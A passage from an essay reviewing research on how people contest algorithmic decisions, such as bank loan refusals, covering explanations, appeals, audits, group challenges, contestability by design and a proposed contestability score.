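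An applicant can have some of these without the others. The applicant who took parental leave might feel well treated because the bank's letter was considerate, even though the bank wrongly refused her. She might understand the bank's definition of continuous employment without realizing that her contract gives her an argument against it. She might also find that argument, send in her employer's letter and never hear back. Yurrita (2023) criticizes most studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves and not connecting them to the right to contest, in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*.

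### Feeling fairly treated

Offering people an appeal doesn't always make them feel better about a decision. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on social media moderation that compared several kinds of appeal with having no appeal. None of the appeals improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy people found the decisions, or how much control they felt they had. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision itself, the system's inconsistency, the use of automation and the goal of moderating content at all. An appeal that can only restore a deleted post addresses only the first of these objections.

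A later experiment on lending had a more positive result. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional applicant whose loan it had refused. Some participants saw an explanation that gave the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to an approval. Some read that an employee checked the system's less confident decisions. Participants also read that Kim either couldn't contest the refusal, could object and send more information to the same system, or could ask a different person for a new decision.

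Explanations improved people's ratings of the information Kim received, and the chance to contest improved their ratings of the procedure. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight of the original decision made a difference. But people still didn't think Kim had much of a say, even with an appeal. These are their average ratings on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree):

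| What Kim could do | Kim had a voice | Kim could influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a human for a new decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

The improvement in the procedure's overall rating is also less impressive than it looks. The rating averaged seven items, and the appeals had by far their largest effect on the item about whether the decision could be corrected. Answering that item was close to reporting whether Kim had an appeal, which participants had just read about.

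Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional applicant because people tend to judge a process by whether it gives them what they want. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer found that a favorable outcome was the strongest single predictor of how fair people thought an AI system was. A bank could therefore improve its fairness ratings by approving more loans, including ones it should refuse. The ratings still matter, since someone who thinks she has no influence over the outcome may not bother to appeal, but they don't measure whether appeals correct mistakes.

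### Understanding the decision

In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026) studied how people new to AI use explanations to learn about a system and make decisions about it. They gave eight focus groups and 12 individuals explanations that were organized around questions and covered four categories of information. The groups could work out together what an explanation meant, but they relied heavily on social dynamics. People working alone could concentrate better but had nobody to discuss their ideas with.

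An applicant might therefore benefit from reading her refusal letter alone before showing it to friends, so that the most confident person doesn't decide what it means. However, participants in this study were considering an AI system's merits and harms, which is closer to challenging a bank's general rule than to contesting one refusal.

People who understand an AI system better may still miss its mistakes. In a 2025 study by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, a conversational assistant improved people's understanding of an AI system, but they still relied on that system too much.

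### Finding a real error

Before their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people to pick the two of five kinds of explanation that would best help an applicant know what to use in a challenge. The combination of factor weights and counterfactuals received 29% of the choices, compared with 21% for weights alone and 17% for counterfactuals alone. Almost half of the participants wanted to contest the factors or their weights, which a counterfactual alone doesn't show. The poll measured preferences, not whether people could find a mistake using the explanations they chose.

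For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each read a fictional warning letter from their city about an illegal holiday rental, followed by information about the AI system that had flagged them. The system was based on one that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use as of January 2024.

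Everyone most wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet listed the features that had raised their risk score, but this didn't satisfy them. One participant complained that a probability could be based on a thousand things and said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." People wanted to know whether they had broken a rule, whether the city had overlooked their license, or whether it wrongly believed they had rented out a home.

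Each of these calls for a different response. Someone with a license can send a copy, but someone who never rented out her home has to prove that something didn't happen. That last situation was the only one in which some participants began to question the AI system itself.

How much participants could do with technical details depended on their background. Those who knew little about AI mostly weren't interested in how the system worked, because they didn't know how they would use the information. Even people who knew a lot about AI had doubts, unless they also had experience with AI fairness. Participants with that experience were prepared to challenge the weights, the model's robustness and the way the city had developed it, but only two of the 21 worked on AI from a fairness perspective. A bank that responds to calls for transparency by publishing its technical documentation may mainly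 help people who already know what to look for.

Some people can identify a mistake without any explanation. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) mentions Lance Brown Eyes, who had a good idea of what had gone wrong when Facebook, which had a "real name" policy at the time, suspended his account. The applicant who took parental leave is in a harder position, because the bank's record of her career break is accurate and the fault is in a definition she may never have seen.

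No published experiment appears to have measured whether argument-based explanations help people catch errors. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) say future evaluations should test how easily people can find and correct mistakes. They also ask whether inspecting a system's arguments takes longer than working without the system. In the ArgEval test on brain tumor treatments, researchers' corrections improved hundreds of recommendations, but the researchers already knew the right answers.

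A good experiment would need to include sound decisions as well as mistaken ones. Suppose two groups each review 20 loan refusals, 10 of which are mistaken. The first group gets lists of features and the second gets argument graphs. Both groups object to 8 of the mistaken refusals, but the first also objects to 7 of the sound ones, and the second to only 1. The researchers would also have to check people's reasons, since someone can object to a mistaken refusal for a reason unrelated to the mistake.

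### Getting it corrected

These studies of explanations and appeals don't follow real disputes to see whether anyone fixed the mistake. Stewart's review of legal cases includes outcomes, but people who go to court are unusually determined or have lawyers.

An appeal system can have a high success rate and still leave most wrong decisions in place. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Twenty people appeal, including 18 of those wrongly refused, and the bank reverses those 18 decisions. Ninety percent of appeals have succeeded, but 82 people who should have got loans still don't have them.

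A high success rate for appeals could mean that the reviewers are fair, that the original decisions were careless, or that only people with overwhelming evidence bothered to appeal. A low rate could mean that the original decisions were good or that the reviewers reject everything. To tell these apart, the bank would have to recheck a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones.

### Who does the work

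An appeal process requires the person the system may have wronged to read the explanation, find the mistake, collect evidence and follow up. Yurrita and colleagues report a consensus among their interviewees that affected people aren't responsible for correcting an AI system's mistakes. A few interviewees thought that people the system had wrongly flagged should get compensation for the time they spent proving the mistake.

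Contesting a decision is harder for some people than for others, so even a perfectly accurate appeal process can increase inequality. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants who have flexible jobs and experience with paperwork, and another 100 who work long shifts and speak little of the bank's language. Forty people in the first group appeal, compared with five in the second, and every appeal succeeds. That leaves 60 people wrongly refused in the first group and 95 in the second.

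An appeal process can also protect the institution that runs it. A bank could present a low number of appeals as evidence that its customers are satisfied, even if many of them never understood the letter. In the loan experiment, participants rated the procedure more highly because Kim was allowed to contest the refusal, although the story didn't include an appeal. A bank may therefore gain much of the reputational benefit of an appeal process without correcting anything. Metikoš similarly criticized the legal right to an explanation as a procedural sedative.

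These are good reasons not to rely on individual appeals alone, but they aren't reasons to abolish them. Without appeals, the refusals would have stood for the 45 people in the example who won. The submissions that Lyons and colleagues analyzed also treated contestability as one part of a broader system of regulation, and raised the issue of unequal power between the person affected and the decision maker.

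### Representatives and groups

Someone who regularly handles such cases can do much of the work for the applicant. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counselors to design an interface for understanding and contesting a welfare fraud detection system's decisions. The counselors cared most about getting information on the procedure and having tools to explore the model's predictions. They wanted short, easily understood explanations that took account of how the information might affect a client emotionally. The study found that explanations could help counselors identify reasons for a challenge and discuss them with clients.

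A debt adviser can use more detail than most clients would want. A bank could, for example, let the adviser test different inputs and give the applicant a short statement of the rule. The adviser would also see many refusals and might recognize a problem that looks like bad luck to each client. However, advisers can help only the people who reach them.

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues studied how people follow up and contest decisions about free land and housing in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. They use the term "accompaniment", from global health, for the open-ended work of supporting someone through the process. If a refusal letter only lists phone numbers, the applicant has to make the first move. The paper suggests that a system could instead ask applicants whether they want to be put in touch with someone. It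 also calls for more resources for the people who support applicants, since otherwise the burden would just move to overstretched advisers.

Many of Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees wanted an independent third party with both legal and technical knowledge. They also thought challenging the AI system, as opposed to their own warning, would be more realistic if they did it as a group. One said he wouldn't immediately try to discredit the system if he were the only person he knew who had received the letter, but that if others had received it too, they could form a consortium.

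Groups can find evidence that isn't visible in a single case. One refusal after parental leave could have many explanations, but 30 such refusals of people whose contracts continued would point to the bank's definition as the cause. Group challenges can work. In *Houston Federation of Teachers*, the teachers' union won an agreement that covered teachers who hadn't sued. Students in the UK also protested together in 2020, after an algorithm helped determine their exam grades. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) describes signs that read "Your algorithm does not know me." The government soon abandoned the algorithm's grades.

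Those students knew that thousands of others were in the same position. Refused borrowers usually don't know one another, and the bank can't simply publish their names. It could ask each borrower for permission to pass their details to a consumer organization, which could look for patterns. Group challenges are also less useful for mistakes that affect one person, such as a wrongly recorded payment.

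### Finding errors before anyone complains

An audit can find mistakes affecting people who would never appeal. If an auditor rechecks 100 randomly chosen refusals out of 1,000 and finds that 10 were wrong, the bank has probably made about 100 such mistakes and should look for the rest. But an auditor who sees only the bank's files can't discover what they leave out. Our applicant's file shows a six-month gap in her work, and the auditor wouldn't know that her contract continued unless someone asked her.

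The bank could ask her before it decides. One interviewee proposed that a city should contact people before issuing a warning, tell them why the system flagged them and discuss whether the system had made a mistake. If it had, the city would stop it from flagging them again. *Contestability on the Margins* suggests asking applicants for more information when a decision is close to the boundary between approval and refusal.

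That would help borderline applicants, but a system can also be wrong when its confidence is high. If the bank's rule is to refuse everyone with a career break, an applicant who took parental leave is far from the boundary. The bank could also ask a question whenever a refusal depends on a fact that may have an innocent explanation. "Did your employment contract continue during this break?" would take her a minute to answer and could make an appeal unnecessary.

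Some researchers want to build this kind of opportunity into the whole life of a system, which they call contestability by design. *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), a literature review by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, identifies five features that a contestable system should have, such as built-in safeguards, and six practices for developing one. One practice, an "agonistic" approach, treats disagreement among the people involved as useful. Yurrita and colleagues point out that the framework rests on theoretical claims rather than evidence about what affected people need. Their interviewees supported some similar ideas, including consulting people early in development and starting with a trial period in which the system could issue only first warnings.

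Starting early also changes what an institution has to explain. Yurrita argues for "process-centric" explanations, which cover the reasons for developing and using a system. If a bank had to tell potential borrowers why it planned to count career breaks, someone might ask about parental leave before the bank had refused anyone. But as with appeals, people with more time and confidence are more likely to take part in consultation, so the bank would have to seek out the others.

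### Can contestability be scored?

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose a Contestability Assessment Score that organizations can use to assess their own systems. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines eight properties. For each property, the organization divides the points its system earned by the maximum and multiplies the result by a weight. The table shows this calculation for their example of a bank that scores loan applications with an opaque model.

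| Property | Weight | Bank's points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability, such as keeping logs | 0.12 | 7 of 10 | 0.084 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity to feedback | 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 0.000 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 3 of 10 | 0.021 |
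| Quality of explanations, rated by users | 0.07 | 20 of 50 | 0.028 |

The contributions add up to 0.513, but Moreira and colleagues give the total as 0.44. They also give the bank full marks for safeguards they describe as minimal, because the only options are "none" and "present".

The questionnaire is useful as a checklist. The items under ease of contestation include whether appeals are free and have clear timelines, and whether people can get help in different languages. A bank that goes through them honestly will probably find something to fix.

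The total score is much harder to interpret. A system that let nobody contest anything would lose the points for openness and ease of contestation, but could still score 0.81 if it did perfectly on everything else. Moreira and colleagues give 0.551 to a hospital system for reading chest X-rays, even though patients have no formal way to appeal. High scores for explanations and record-keeping can offset the lack of an appeal in the total, so a bank should have to meet a minimum standard for each property.

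The score also leaves out whether challenges succeed. Moreira and colleagues' mathematical definition of contestability includes the success rate of the group that does worst. But the closest item in the questionnaire gives one point, worth 0.007 of the total, for publishing statistics about past appeals.

The developers of the contestability score acknowledge that it relies on subjective assessments, and they report no test of it against real challenges. To validate it, researchers could score several lenders, recheck a random sample of each lender's refusals, and calculate what share of the mistaken ones had been corrected on appeal. If lenders with higher scores hadn't corrected a larger share of their mistakes, the score would not be measuring contestability.
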